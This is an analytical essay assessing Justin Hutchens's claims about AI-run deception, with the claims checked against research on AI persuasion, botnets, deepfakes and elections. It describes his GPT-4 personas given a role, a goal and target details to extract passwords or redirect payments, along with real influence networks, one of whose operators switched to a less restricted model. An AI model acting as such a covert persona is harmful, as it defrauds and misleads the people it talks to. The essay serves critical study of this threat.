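# Justin Hutchens on AI-driven disinformation and influence operations

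## Who Hutchens is and what he argues

Justin Hutchens, who goes by "Hutch", is an American security practitioner and the author of *The Language of Deception*, a book about the use of AI to deceive people. He worked for years as a penetration tester, someone organisations pay to break into their systems before criminals do. Manipulating people used to require human labour, which limited how many targets a swindler or propagandist could work on at once. Hutchens's central claim is that software that converses like a person removes this limit.

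The claim applies to politics as well as crime. An influence operation is an organised effort, often covert, to shift the opinions or behaviour of a target public, as when a government runs hundreds of fake accounts before another country's election. Disinformation is false information that someone spreads to deceive. Influence operations often use it, but they can also spread true stories under false names. A large language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on one. A deepfake is an AI-made image, recording or video that passes for a real one.

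In security, social engineering means getting into a protected system by manipulating someone who has access to it. Hutchens defines it more broadly in chapter 2 of *The Language of Deception*, as "deliberate efforts to manipulate others, often by means of deceit or misrepresentation". He says it works by exploiting predictable patterns in how people behave, feel and deal with one another. His definition covers a caller who poses as the help desk to get a password, but also a good deal of advertising and campaigning. He names politics and marketing among the settings, and adds that the manipulator is sometimes the target's own government.

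This breadth matters for everything he says about politics, because it lets him treat stealing a password and swaying an electorate as uses of the same technique. But a fraudster needs only one wrong answer from one person and knows at once whether the attempt worked, while someone running an influence operation has to change what many people believe or do and may never find out whether they changed.

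### From the Air Force to Trace3

Hutchens dates his interest to 2004, his last year of high school. He told Sean Martin of ITSPmagazine in a late-2023 podcast interview that a girl he was dating drew him into a conversation about childhood pets at a party. The next day he could not log in to his Gmail account because she had used his first pet's name to answer the security question and reset the password. He already wrote code and had tried breaking into systems, but he had never considered that he could be the vulnerability.

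Hutchens spent five years in the US Air Force working on cyber warfare, threat intelligence and vulnerability management, according to an early biography at InfoconDB, a database of hacker conferences. He then worked in private consulting, where he did penetration tests and red-team exercises, in which testers play a real attacker. He also spent more than a decade building automated web bots and "violating terms of service", according to the same biography. He later moved into research and development. By April 2024, when he appeared on CyberArk's podcast *Trust Issues*, he was an innovation principal at Trace3, a technology consultancy, where he followed what venture capitalists were funding and advised customers on new products. A 2025 speaker biography lists the same post and master's degrees in information systems and business administration. None of these jobs, as he and his biographers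 describe them, involved measuring public opinion.

Hutchens began researching conversational machines as a side project in 2014. He presented the work at the ToorCon conference in San Diego in 2016, when chatbots were, by his account, comical. He resumed it in 2020 after coming across GPT-3, an OpenAI predecessor of ChatGPT, and built automated personas designed to get people to reveal personal details. He showed the results in 2022 at DEF CON, a very large hacking convention, in a side event with fewer than fifty people present at any time. ChatGPT came out that November. He writes in the book's introduction that a year later the queue for the same event wrapped around the building.

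By then he was writing the book, with a quota of 900 words a day. Wiley released it at the end of 2023, although its catalogue gives the date as January 2024. He also writes Sociosploit, a blog on ways to exploit people through social websites, and hosts The Cyber Cognition Podcast with Len Noe, a hacker who works at CyberArk.

### The argument of the book

In Chapter 1, Hutchens treats it as certain that someone will turn language models against people, and he considers how. People might manipulate AI systems, AI systems might manipulate people on other people's orders, or AI systems might become sentient (capable of experience) and put their own interests above those of their makers. He first sets aside the third possibility, then bases his case on the second.

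Hutchens calls the fear of conscious machines the "sentience scare". In *Consciousness, Sentience, and Understanding*, the book's fifth chapter, he describes it as "a major distraction", though he doesn't dismiss it merely because it resembles the plot of a film. He sets it aside because of how language models work. In chapter 6, *The Imitation Game*, he quotes the Imperial College researcher Murray Shanahan, who says that whatever the application, the underlying model generates statistically likely continuations of word sequences. A model produces text about grief or affection because people wrote about them in the text it learned from. *Testing for Sentience in AI*, an article in Built In, takes a similar view of the evidence. It says that fluent language once counted as some sign of consciousness, but that with these models there is reason to think the test has been gamed.

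That removes a reason to believe in sentient machines without giving a reason to rule them out. Hutchens mostly respects the difference, writing in chapter 1 that models "most likely" have no emotions. He is less consistent about what a model is. In the same chapter he calls it "certainly far more than just statistics" and, some pages later, only a statistical model. He explained it better in the ITSPmagazine interview, where he said that the model is autocomplete, but that autocomplete at this scale works only because something akin to an understanding of the logical relations between words has emerged in it.

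The step from "not conscious" to "not the danger" is weaker. A chess program beats people without wanting anything, and an AI system could likewise pursue a goal its makers never intended without feeling anything. Hutchens knows of this worry. The publisher's description lists the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what people intend, among the book's speculative future risks, and he and Noe later devoted a podcast episode to alignment research on leading models. But the term "sentience scare" treats the fear of conscious AI and the fear of AI with unintended goals as one, and his argument addresses only the first.

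Hutchens's argument depends only on how a machine behaves, so it holds whatever does or does not lie behind that behavior. In chapter 1, he defines social intelligence as the ability to understand and handle social situations. He attributes only the *semblance* of it to language models, meaning conversation that would fool a reasonable person who did not know that a machine was producing it. He takes the idea from Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, now better known as the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges text with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine's task is easier in Hutchens's version because the person, unlike Turing's interrogator, isn't looking for a machine. He uses the phrase "natural Turing test" for the everyday situation of having to judge whether an online contact is human.

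The evidence in chapter 1 that models have crossed this line is anecdotal. Users of the dating app Tinder were pasting ChatGPT's replies into their chats, apparently with success. Peabody College at Vanderbilt University had to apologise after sending its students a message of condolence about a mass shooting, with a note at the bottom saying that ChatGPT had helped to write it. Hutchens thinks the message would have passed as heartfelt without the note, and he may be right, but nobody tested this. On Tinder, a person still chose the target and decided what to send, so the case shows that ChatGPT can write good enough replies, but not whether it could run the courtship alone.

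Hutchens told Martin that he worries more about people who don't know they are using a chatbot than about people who knowingly use one and get a made-up answer, since an informed user can allow for that. Anybody can connect a language model to an email, LinkedIn or Slack account, give it a name and a purpose, and leave it to talk to people.

Martin asked why it should matter whether a stranger who is after your credit card number is human. Hutchens agreed that it doesn't matter in any single conversation, but said that machines change the number of conversations. He explained on the CyberArk podcast that a hacker's script can send hundreds of thousands of data packets in seconds, whereas social engineering is slow because someone has to win each victim's trust. Scam operations also need staff, and only so many people are willing or desperate enough to do the work. Once a machine handles the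 conversations, the remaining cost is computing, and an operator who pays for it can scale "infinitely". This is the reasoning behind a line from chapter 1 that interviewers like to quote to him, "the era when machines will hack humans is upon us."

"Infinitely" is too strong. Bots need accounts and phone numbers, which companies can close, and their targets have limited time to talk. The argument also fits crime better than politics. A gang is limited by how many people it can recruit, and a trick that fails nineteen times in twenty is still profitable if it costs almost nothing. A government that wants to sway a foreign public can already hire people to do it, so cheap software mainly saves it money, while small groups that can't afford staff stand to gain more.

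### Why the models are good at it

On the CyberArk podcast, Hutchens gave two causes for the social skill of language models. The first is the attention mechanism, the core of the transformer design these models use. He said it compares every word in a conversation with every other word, so the system can pick up on subtleties that a human listener would miss. The second is training on human approval, in which people respond to the model's answers and the ones that "resonate with us the most" are rewarded.

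This is a fair sketch, but its simplifications affect the conclusion. Models work on tokens, which are often pieces of words. For each token, the attention mechanism computes a score against the other tokens available to it, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and blends the information from those tokens in proportion. In GPT models, only the earlier tokens are available. Attention lets a model use a detail from far back in the conversation, but nothing in the procedure is social. The same arithmetic is used for computer code, and giving a word a high weight is not the same as noticing that the speaker is lonely.

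The social content in a model's output comes from its training text. The Conversation's *Google's powerful AI spotlights a human cognitive glitch*, a 2022 explainer, lists three reasons why models sound human: they link distant words, they are trained on more or less the whole internet, and they have so many adjustable internal settings that engineers struggle to say why a model produces one sentence and not another. Hutchens left the training text out of his podcast answer, but it is prominent in his book. He says in chapter 1 that people write their humanity into their language, and that developers fed the models an enormous sample of it.

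Training on approval is also less direct than he made it sound. In the usual method, human raters compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers adjust the language model to score well with that second model. Raters are generally asked to judge whether an answer is helpful, accurate and harmless. Warmth can lead them to prefer an answer, but it is one factor among several, and the same training teaches models to refuse some requests, including those for help with fraud.

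Hutchens's own work suggests that approval training matters less to the imitation than he implies. GPT-3, as OpenAI first offered it in 2020, had not gone through this training. To get it to play a help-desk engineer trying to obtain a password, he had to write the start of an invented conversation for it to continue. With later models he could simply state who the model should be and what it should try to obtain. GPT-3 had therefore probably learned to sound like a help-desk engineer from text alone, and the later training made that ability easy for anyone to use. This change may matter more to his argument about labour, since it lowered the skill that an operator needs.

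### Reception, and how much of the work is about politics

Abdul Samad (2024), who reviewed the book for E-International Relations, found it intelligible and engaging. He thought its approach was novel because it locates the threat in the appearance of sentience rather than in sentience itself. He complained that Hutchens considers only what malicious people will do with language models and neglects the models' uses in healthcare, education, customer service and industry.

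Hutchens had used the same phrase a few months earlier, when he told Martin that any very powerful technology becomes a double-edged sword. He added that this one is not "inherently" deceptive and that he uses it to speed up his own work. On the CyberArk podcast he recommended language models to defenders, for instance to sift criminals' online conversations for warnings of an attack. Samad himself notes that Hutchens says repeatedly in the book that the fault lies with people's intentions. Samad's complaint is therefore about proportion, and it is correct, but it is a weak objection to a book about weapons. More chapters on healthcare would not have helped a reader judge whether the deception works as well as Hutchens expects, and Samad largely takes his word for that.

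Only a small part of what Hutchens has published concerns influence on whole publics. The publisher advertises his book as covering disinformation and psychological operations, the military term for planned messages meant to affect what an audience feels and does. In Chapter 1, Hutchens predicts that governments will use AI "to distribute propaganda and control sociopolitical narratives" and that politicians will use it to deceive and to win favour. As support, he cites a 2017 speech in which Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. That remark is evidence of ambition but doesn't concern propaganda. Two later section headings plainly concern politics. "Propaganda" appears in a chapter on the history of technology and social engineering, and "Sociopolitical Destabilization" is one of six sections in an eighteen-page chapter that also covers cloned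 voices and robots.

Hutchens says a little more on the subject in interviews and podcasts. In the ITSPmagazine conversation, he said that AI disinformation is destabilising society. He cited news stories about a false picture of an explosion at the Pentagon and a rumour about the president of Gabon, then discussed how one might prove where content comes from. He and Noe devoted a 2024 episode to *Elections and Political Stability*, but only one of the five articles linked in its notes is about an election, and it was written by a company that sells protection against impersonation. Later episodes covered deepfakes, digital deception, the video generator Sora 2 and plausible deniability. As a guest on CYBR.HAK.CAST, a hacking conference's podcast, he discussed AI-driven attacks and automated social engineering.

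The book's seven appendices, about sixty pages in all, document what he built. Their titles refer to bots, ways past the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, tuning attacks and remotely controlling hacked machines. The appendix on pretexts, the false stories that a social engineer tells, has three worked examples: impersonating the Social Security Administration, stealing login details and committing wire fraud.

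## Automated personas, from dating sites to GPT-4

Hutchens has twice built software to get secrets out of people by chatting with them. He used the first system on strangers in the mid-2010s, when chatbots were poor. He kept the second, which ran on GPT-3 and later GPT-4, away from the public, so he has a success rate only for the weaker system.

### The dating-site experiment

Hutchens's first system was a set of synthetic personas, invented identities run by software and posing as real people, which he put on free dating sites. He got the idea from losing his Gmail account. People getting to know each other often ask about pets, and he reasoned that strangers on a dating site would be as unguarded as he had been. His bots made small talk and, at a random point, slipped in a password-reset question like the one about his first pet. Few sites then required a second proof of identity, such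 as a code sent to a phone, so the right answer could be enough to take over an account.

*OkStupid and Plenty of Phish* (Hutchens, 2016), the abstract of a twenty-minute talk at ToorCon, describes a subculture of hobbyists who compete to write bots that pass Turing tests. Their methods included fuzzy string matching, in which a program compares an incoming message with stored phrases and accepts close matches. Hutchens told the security podcast Barcode that anyone who talked to one of his bots for long would have realised it was a machine, but that about 5% of people were fooled in short conversations of perhaps ten to twenty exchanges. He attributed this to their wish for a connection with somebody.

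He has given the success rate several times, always from memory and years later. He put it at "less than 10%" in ITSPmagazine's *Ethical Dilemmas in the Age of AI* (2023), about 5% when he spoke to Sean Martin later that year, and generally under 5% in CyberArk's *Adversarial AI's Advance* (2024). A true rate slightly below 5% would fit all three.

The bigger problem is that he gives no sample size, either in the interviews or in the abstract. Five successes in a hundred conversations would be compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%, while a hundred successes in two thousand would narrow the range to about 4% to 6%. He has spoken of "thousands of people", which suggests the larger sample. It is also unclear what the 5% is a share of. Many people on dating sites never answer a first message, so the rate among those who kept chatting for ten exchanges would be much higher than the rate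 among everyone the bots approached.

Hutchens says that if a system talks to thousands of people a day, a 5% success rate still means hundreds of possible credentials. The arithmetic is right, but even two hundred answers a day would take four thousand daily conversations, all from accounts that the dating sites haven't yet closed. To use an answer as a credential, the attacker also has to know which email or bank account belongs to the person behind the dating profile, and that the account uses that particular question. Hutchens doesn't say that he tried any of the answers on a real account. He mostly calls them "possible" or "potential" credentials, but on the CyberArk podcast he spoke of "potentially hundreds of compromised accounts".

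In the 2016 abstract, Hutchens promises to show how dating bots could spread malware, carry out phishing (tricking people into handing over login details) and get into company networks, and how to find employees of a chosen company or government agency on a dating site. The abstract doesn't mention recovery questions, though the talk may well have covered them. The version he now tells in interviews, which includes the 5% figure, comes from 2023 and later.

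I see no reason to doubt that a small minority of people told a friendly stranger the name of their first dog.

But a pet's name doesn't feel like a secret, so the bots had no resistance to overcome. They didn't have to change anyone's mind either, so the experiment provides only limited evidence about persuasion.

### The GPT-3 and GPT-4 personas

During the COVID-19 pandemic, some hospitals put Amazon's Alexa speakers in patients' rooms as an alternative to the nurse call button. Hutchens and his colleagues found that someone with less than a minute alone with the device could change how it responded. A patient who asked for medicine would then hear a request for their name and social security number, supposedly to confirm their identity. Patients already trusted the speaker, so it didn't need to pass for a person.

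Hutchens went back to personas after he came across GPT-3. To his credit, he told Martin that by then he had come to think it was probably wrong to have tried his bots on thousands of people who had never agreed to it. He therefore built the new systems without deploying them, so nobody knows how well they would have worked.

The design had three parts. Each system received a role to play, a goal to pursue and some facts about the person it was talking to, of the sort that anyone can read on a social media profile. On Barcode, Hutchens described three scenarios that he had built with GPT-4:

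- A help-desk worker needs the target's password to carry out a critical update.
- An official from the Social Security Administration warns that the target's number has leaked, and offers free credit monitoring to anyone who confirms their details.
- An employee of a supplier says that the firm's bank account has been compromised and asks for payments to go to a new one.

All three are old frauds, but the software could now keep a conversation going and respond to whatever the target said, which a phishing email can't do. In the Phillip Wylie Show's *AI's Impact on Cybersecurity*, Hutchens pointed to this change from a single message to a conversation, which might take place on a company's internal chat.

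He was most struck that the systems used persuasion tactics he hadn't asked for. They said that management was behind the request, or that they would be in trouble if it failed. They were friendly in a way that invited a favour in return. Human fraudsters rely on the same appeals to authority and reciprocity.

This is unsurprising, because the models' training data includes many examples of office workers invoking the boss. The roles also supplied part of the tactic, since a government official has authority before speaking. It still matters in practice, because an operator can use these tactics without knowing any psychology. But it shows only that the models attempt persuasion. Testing whether a wary accountant would have changed the bank details would require an experiment with human participants.

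### The argument from scale

Hutchens still worries, because fraudsters run short of willing accomplices but can always buy more computing power. At the dating-site success rate of 5%, an operator needs twenty conversations for each answer. If each conversation takes a person an hour, learning one pet's name takes half a week's work, which is hardly worth it. Software can hold all twenty conversations at once, which makes the fraud profitable.

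The weak part of Hutchens's argument is his claim about accomplices. He acknowledged that scam operations exploit people in desperate situations, and many of those people aren't willing participants. *Online Scam Operations and Trafficking into Forced Criminality in Southeast Asia*, a 2023 report by the UN human rights office, cited estimates that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and around 100,000 in Cambodia were being forced to run online scams. Criminals evidently could get the labour they needed without willing accomplices. The numbers could also support his argument, since they indicate how much labour scams require and how much a gang would save by automating it.

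The success rate is also likely to fall as the number of conversations grows. Hutchens told CyberArk that he no longer answers the phone unless he knows who is calling, because there are so many scams. If many people do the same, cold calling becomes less profitable for fraudsters. Messages from friendly strangers would probably become less effective too, including the genuine ones.

In the most striking real fraud he mentioned in that interview, the criminals put a lot of work into a single victim rather than relying on scale. An employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with several colleagues, all of them deepfakes, and wired out about $25 million, in a case reported in February 2024.

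Hutchens relied on Imperva, a company that sells protection against bots, for the volume of bots already online. When Martin asked whether people now deal mostly with bots, Hutchens warned that he might misquote the statistics, then said that Imperva's annual review showed "significantly more bot traffic than human traffic". This was an overstatement, since the 2023 *Bad Bot Report*, the latest at the time, attributed 47.4% of the previous year's traffic to bots. The share rose to 49.6% in the 2024 report and to a narrow majority of 51% in the 2025 one. Imperva has a commercial interest in reporting large numbers, and it also sponsored the podcast episode.

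In any case, Imperva's figure measures web traffic rather than conversation, so it can't be used to answer Martin's question. Imperva counts automated requests to websites, which come from search engines indexing pages, shops checking each other's prices and criminals trying stolen passwords. A single program can make millions of requests without messaging anyone. Even if bots generate half of all web traffic, nearly every chat partner could still be human.

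### From fraud to influence

In *about sociosploit*, the page introducing his blog, Hutchens advertises the book as covering autonomous systems "for targeted attacks or for mass manipulation at scale". A low success rate can be enough for an attack and still achieve little in mass manipulation. Suppose a political persona matched the dating bots and persuaded 5% of the people it talked to. Four thousand conversations would produce two hundred converts, whose votes would matter only in a very close race, and only if they lived in the right place and hadn't changed back by polling day. An attacker who steals two hundred passwords can profit from them that day, even if the victims regret it a week later.

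The operator also has to keep the accounts running for much longer. A fraudster can abandon an account after one success, but a persona meant to shape opinion needs followers, or at least people who keep talking to it. The longer it takes to gather them, the more chances the platform has to shut the account down.

Later evidence supports Hutchens on AI's persuasive skill. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is the closest thing to the test that Hutchens never ran on his GPT personas. Charity fundraising is honest, unlike wire fraud, but both depend on getting someone to part with money after a conversation.

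Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested gradual influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

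These results are awkward for a theory built on deception, because the machine that openly tried to persuade people had a large effect and the hidden attempt had almost none. The comparison isn't exact, since the chatbot concealed its purpose, while Hutchens's personas conceal that they are machines. A persona posing as a friend might do better than a chatbot dropping hints. The hints may also have achieved little because eight weeks of them contained less argument than one frank conversation, rather than because their purpose was hidden. Even so, anyone who wants to move opinion by 21 points has to get people to sit through a political argument, and outside an experiment most of them can leave.

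Even a 1-point shift could decide a close election if it reached most of the electorate and lasted, but the operator would need control of a chatbot that millions of people already use. That is a different threat from a swarm of fake personas, and only a few companies or governments could carry it out.

### Operations outside the laboratory

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes fox8, an early network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write their posts. The researchers found the accounts by searching for the stock phrases ChatGPT uses to refuse requests, which the accounts had posted by mistake. Hutchens had warned businesses in ITSPmagazine's 2023 interview that language models behave unpredictably and that a person should check their output. Botnet operators who do the same lose some of the labour savings of automation.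 Fox8 mostly promoted cryptocurrency websites, so it is closer to fraud and spam than to politics. It is also weak evidence of how common such networks were, because a more careful operator would have filtered out the refusals.

By 2025 the technique had reached politics. *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms* (2025), a report by Anthropic, describes a commercial operation that used the company's Claude models to run more than 100 personas on Facebook and X for clients with different political aims. Claude wrote comments and decided whether each persona should like, share, answer or ignore a post. Hutchens had predicted that software would replace staff in this way. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral. This doesn't prove the operation failed, since the operator seemed to care more about lasting presence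 than attention, but it isn't evidence of changed opinions either.

The case that most resembles Hutchens's design is GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose internal documents reached researchers at Vanderbilt University. Benson and Goldstein (2025) described the documents in the New York Times essay *The Era of A.I. Propaganda Has Arrived, and America Must Act*. According to the documents, the company collected data on individuals and used it to tailor personas and messages to them, much as Hutchens had given GPT-4 a role, a goal and facts about the target. It had compiled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. The documents suggest that it also targeted Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy denied having built a bot network or worked on elections.

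If the documents are accurate, a company with much greater resources than Hutchens arrived at the same design and wanted to use it for politics, which is good evidence that he understood what such operators would find attractive. The documents are weaker evidence that the design works, because profiling members of Congress doesn't show that the company ran a campaign against them, and a company describing its own product has every reason to make it sound effective.

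## The Pentagon picture, the Gabon rumour and elections

Hutchens gave Sean Martin two political examples, a fake picture and a real video that some viewers took for a fake. Neither involves a machine that talks to people. He uses them to argue that AI can do political damage without persuading anyone, because people who know that anything could be fake stop believing what they see.

### The Pentagon picture

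On the morning of 22 May 2023, a picture of black smoke rising beside what looked like the Pentagon spread on Twitter. Accounts with paid verification ticks shared it, including one posing as a Bloomberg news feed, as did the Russian state broadcaster RT. The picture was probably AI-made, since a fence in it blended into the crowd barriers. Nobody nearby posted another photograph, which would be odd if there had been an explosion in a busy suburb. The fire department in Arlington, Virginia, where the Pentagon is located, announced the same morning that there had been no explosion.

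Hutchens told Martin that the picture was soon debunked but had meanwhile caused "a significant dive in the stock markets". "Significant" is hard to defend. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell about 0.3%, which is less than it moves on an ordinary day, and recovered within minutes.

In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted one sentence, with no picture, falsely saying that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 fell by nearly 1% before recovering, about three times as much as it fell in 2023. The agency's name evidently helped the hoaxers more than a convincing photograph would have.

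Hutchens told Barcode that he had built automated trading systems well over a decade earlier. He described flash crashes, in which such systems react to one another so fast that a market plunges and recovers within minutes. If programs that scan social media for bad news did much of the selling in May 2023, the dip is poor evidence of what people believed. It is better evidence of the risk of market manipulation, which is closer to his own field. The 0.3% fall in the index was worth roughly $100 billion on paper, and someone who had bet on a fall before posting the picture could have made money from it.

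### The Gabon rumour

President Ali Bongo of Gabon fell ill in Saudi Arabia in October 2018 and disappeared from public view. His government waited until 9 December to confirm that he had suffered a stroke, and in the meantime released only a few photographs and a silent video. On 31 December he gave his usual New Year's address, recorded at Gabon's embassy in Morocco. He mumbled, his right arm barely moved, and his expression looked strange. A week later, soldiers seized the national broadcaster and called on the public to rise up.

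In Hutchens's account, the attempted coup happened because people came to believe that the address was a deepfake and that Bongo was dead. He says the insurrection happened "just because of the awareness of the fact that it could be" a deepfake.

Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019) traces the rumour to Bongo's critics, among them Bruno Ben Moubamba, a politician who had twice run against him. Moubamba pointed out that Bongo's eyes moved out of time with his jaw. Others counted about thirteen blinks in two minutes, less than half the usual number.

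The soldiers made a different complaint in the statement that their leader, Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang, read on air, which Financial Afrik (2019) printed in full. He said that the address had been meant to end the debate about Bongo's health but had instead strengthened doubts about whether Bongo could do the job. He accused the regime of putting on show a sick man who had lost several of his physical and mental faculties, and called the spectacle a disgrace to the country. This complaint makes sense only if the man in the video was Bongo. A listener who already knew the rumour might have taken the words "manipulation" and "theatricalisation" as a hint at it, but Ondo Obiang was describing the display of an invalid. He also blamed the country's rulers for killing young people after the disputed election of August 2016.

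Ondo Obiang's later account doesn't mention a deepfake either. According to L'Union (2021), a Gabonese newspaper that relied on a prisoners' rights group for its report of his testimony, he told the court that he had noticed movements of arms and mercenaries after the stroke. He said he suspected people within the regime of planning to take power and had launched a counter-attack. As a defendant, he had good reason to present the coup as an act of loyalty. Saying he had believed an impostor was running the country would have helped that defence, but he isn't reported to have said so.

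Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist then at Dartmouth College, told Mother Jones that something in the video didn't look right, while the detection company Deeptrace Labs thought it was genuine, though neither was certain. By that October, forensic analysis had found no sign of alteration, according to MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn’t the deepfakes themselves* (2019). MIT's online exhibit *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* attributes Bongo's appearance to make-up, poor health and cosmetic surgery. Failing to find a forgery doesn't prove that a video is authentic, but Bongo was plainly alive. He remained president until another group of soldiers overthrew him in August 2023.

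The causal claim is therefore wrong, or at least unsupported. The address helped to provoke the coup attempt because it showed how ill the president was. Gaulme (2023), writing for the French research institute Ifri, also attributes the attempt to Bongo's failing health. MIT Technology Review makes a weaker claim than Hutchens, that the idea of deepfakes accelerated the unravelling of an already precarious situation. This is possible, since the rumour may have deepened public distrust, but there was little sign that the public was ready to act on it. *Tensions running high in Gabon*, by Eva Michaels for the Egmont Institute, describes the plot as the ill-planned work of a few junior officers who didn't control their own unit's weapons. About 300 people gathered outside the broadcaster, and the police soon dispersed them.

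The suspicion also probably didn't depend on AI. Julie Owono of Internet Without Borders, the group that drew attention to the rumour, said in the Berkman Klein Center's *Welcome to the age of uncertainty* (2019) that some people thought someone else might be impersonating the president, which an actor could do without AI. In the same month as Bongo's address, President Muhammadu Buhari of Nigeria, who had also spent months abroad for medical treatment, publicly denied that he had died and been replaced by a double. People had reasons to suspect Gabon's government, because the constitution would have required an election within sixty days if it had declared Bongo unfit, and his family had held power for half a century. Marc Ona Essangui, a Gabonese activist, thought the government was hiding how ill Bongo was and that the man in the video was really him.

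### Doubt, prior beliefs and the liar's dividend

Hutchens argues that once people learn from these cases that recordings can be fabricated, and find that they can't tell which ones are, they stop accepting new information and fall back on what they already believe. In his account, groups with different beliefs then drift further apart, conflict grows and political institutions weaken. On Barcode he said that social platforms contribute to this because they profile their users and "pander to that profile" until a moderate conservative or liberal has become an extremist. People who no longer know what is real then cling to the opinions that the platform has already made more extreme.

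The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a liar gains from being able to dismiss real evidence as fake. The idea is narrower than Hutchens's because it requires someone with something to deny, whereas in his account nobody has to lie. Sam Gregory of Witness, which helps people document human rights abuses, gave MIT Technology Review an example from Brazil, where people who film police killings fear that the authorities will dismiss the footage as fake. The Gabon video isn't an example, because the government wanted everyone to believe it.

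The liar's dividend has some experimental support. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians involved. Politicians who falsely called a story misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or said nothing. The tactic worked against written reports but largely failed against video. Hutchens expects wider damage to people's general trust in the media, but the false claims didn't reduce it in these experiments. The experiments predate the best video generators, and the excuse may have become more believable since.

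A case from Sudan suggests that the excuse can also fail because of who makes it. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) compares public responses to an actual deepfake and to a tweet by a man named Ardol, who said that opponents had used AI to fake a recording. The tweet drew less trust and more uncertainty than the deepfake. Some people replied that Ardol was too unimportant for anyone to bother faking his voice. They were judging the claim by their opinion of the man, much as Hutchens would predict. However, a comparison of two tweets can't show how common this is.

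The first step in his chain, that people can't tell real from fake, is sound. A guest on Science Friday said people spot fakes only a little better than chance and expected that margin to disappear within months. Political opinion also appears to affect what people find believable. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024), an experiment with 204 people, Republicans found the statements in deepfake videos of President Biden more believable than Democrats or independents did. Party accounted for about 6% of the variation in the ratings, and political ideology for about 23%.

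But these results show only that prior beliefs matter, which was true before deepfakes. Hutchens needs evidence that doubt makes those beliefs matter more. The same experiment gives him little support, because labels telling viewers which videos were fake worked especially well for those who disliked Biden, who had the strongest reason to cling to a false statement that suited them.

The evidence on whether platforms polarise people is mixed. For *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for some 23,000 users for three months during the 2020 American election campaign, and found no measurable difference in how polarised they were. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) showed users of X, formerly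 Twitter, less hostile political content for ten days, and their feelings towards the other party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale. So feeds can affect how people feel about opponents, but neither experiment found an effect nearly large enough to turn moderates into extremists. Years of exposure might have larger effects than these experiments could detect.

This argument is also in tension with Hutchens's argument about personas. If people reject everything that doesn't fit their existing beliefs, a machine will struggle to talk them into anything, yet the persuasion experiments described earlier suggest that machines can change people's minds. Both could be true of different people, or of the same person, who might distrust a video and still listen to a friendly stranger. Hutchens hasn't said whether he expects a society where people believe nothing or one where they believe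 whatever a chatbot tells them, and the two would need different remedies.

### What happened in elections

Hutchens has said little in public about elections. Martin, who had just come from a panel on AI and elections, raised the subject in their interview. Hutchens answered that it opens up "even more opportunities for potential risks" from disinformation, and moved on to Gabon.

Hutchens's 2024 podcast episode with Len Noe, *Elections and Political Stability*, covers the "growing challenges" that technology poses to both, according to ITSPmagazine's notes. The notes contain no forecast to compare with that year's results.

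In their January 2025 episode on deepfakes, Hutchens and Noe talked to Perry Carpenter and Mason Amadeus, hosts of a podcast on AI deception, about how deepfakes affect society and the need for "cognitive defenses". Their October 2025 episode on OpenAI's Sora 2 is subtitled *Deepfake doomscrolling and the erosion of reality*. They list plausible deniability (which is close to the liar's dividend), copyright and the licensing of people's identities among its topics, but not elections.

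His general warning that AI disinformation is destabilising politics can still be checked against events, though it had critics from the start. In the month his book came out, RAND's commentary *Deepfakes Aren't the Disinformation Threat They're Made Out to Be* (2023) described the danger as one that people often warn about but that "always seems just around the corner".

The 2024 elections mostly supported the critics. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examined cases from around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them, including some where campaigns had used AI to improve their own material. Most of the deceptive items would have been cheap to make without AI. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that the problem is demand, because misinformation appeals mainly to people who already agree with it. That partly supports Hutchens, who also thinks people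 believe what suits them, but it gives AI a much smaller role than he does. The collection can't include fakes that nobody noticed or that circulated only in private messages.

Automated accounts were also active in the American campaign. *Digital Yard Signs*, a report from Clemson University, documents a network of at least 686 AI-run accounts that had produced more than 130,000 posts since January 2024. According to Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024), the operators began with ChatGPT and switched in June to Dolphin, a model with fewer restrictions. The accounts also replied to posts about sport to look like ordinary people. Hutchens had predicted this kind of cheap labour, but few people engaged with the posts. Darren Linvill, who co-wrote the report, doubted that AI posts alone would sway many voters. He added that anyone discussing politics online was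 probably still talking to a real person.

The worst institutional shock that year was in Romania. In December, the constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence agencies described a coordinated campaign on TikTok. The annulment is better evidence than Gabon that online manipulation, or the fear of it, can disrupt a state. But the allegations centred on networks of accounts and paid influencers, and did not depend on deepfakes.

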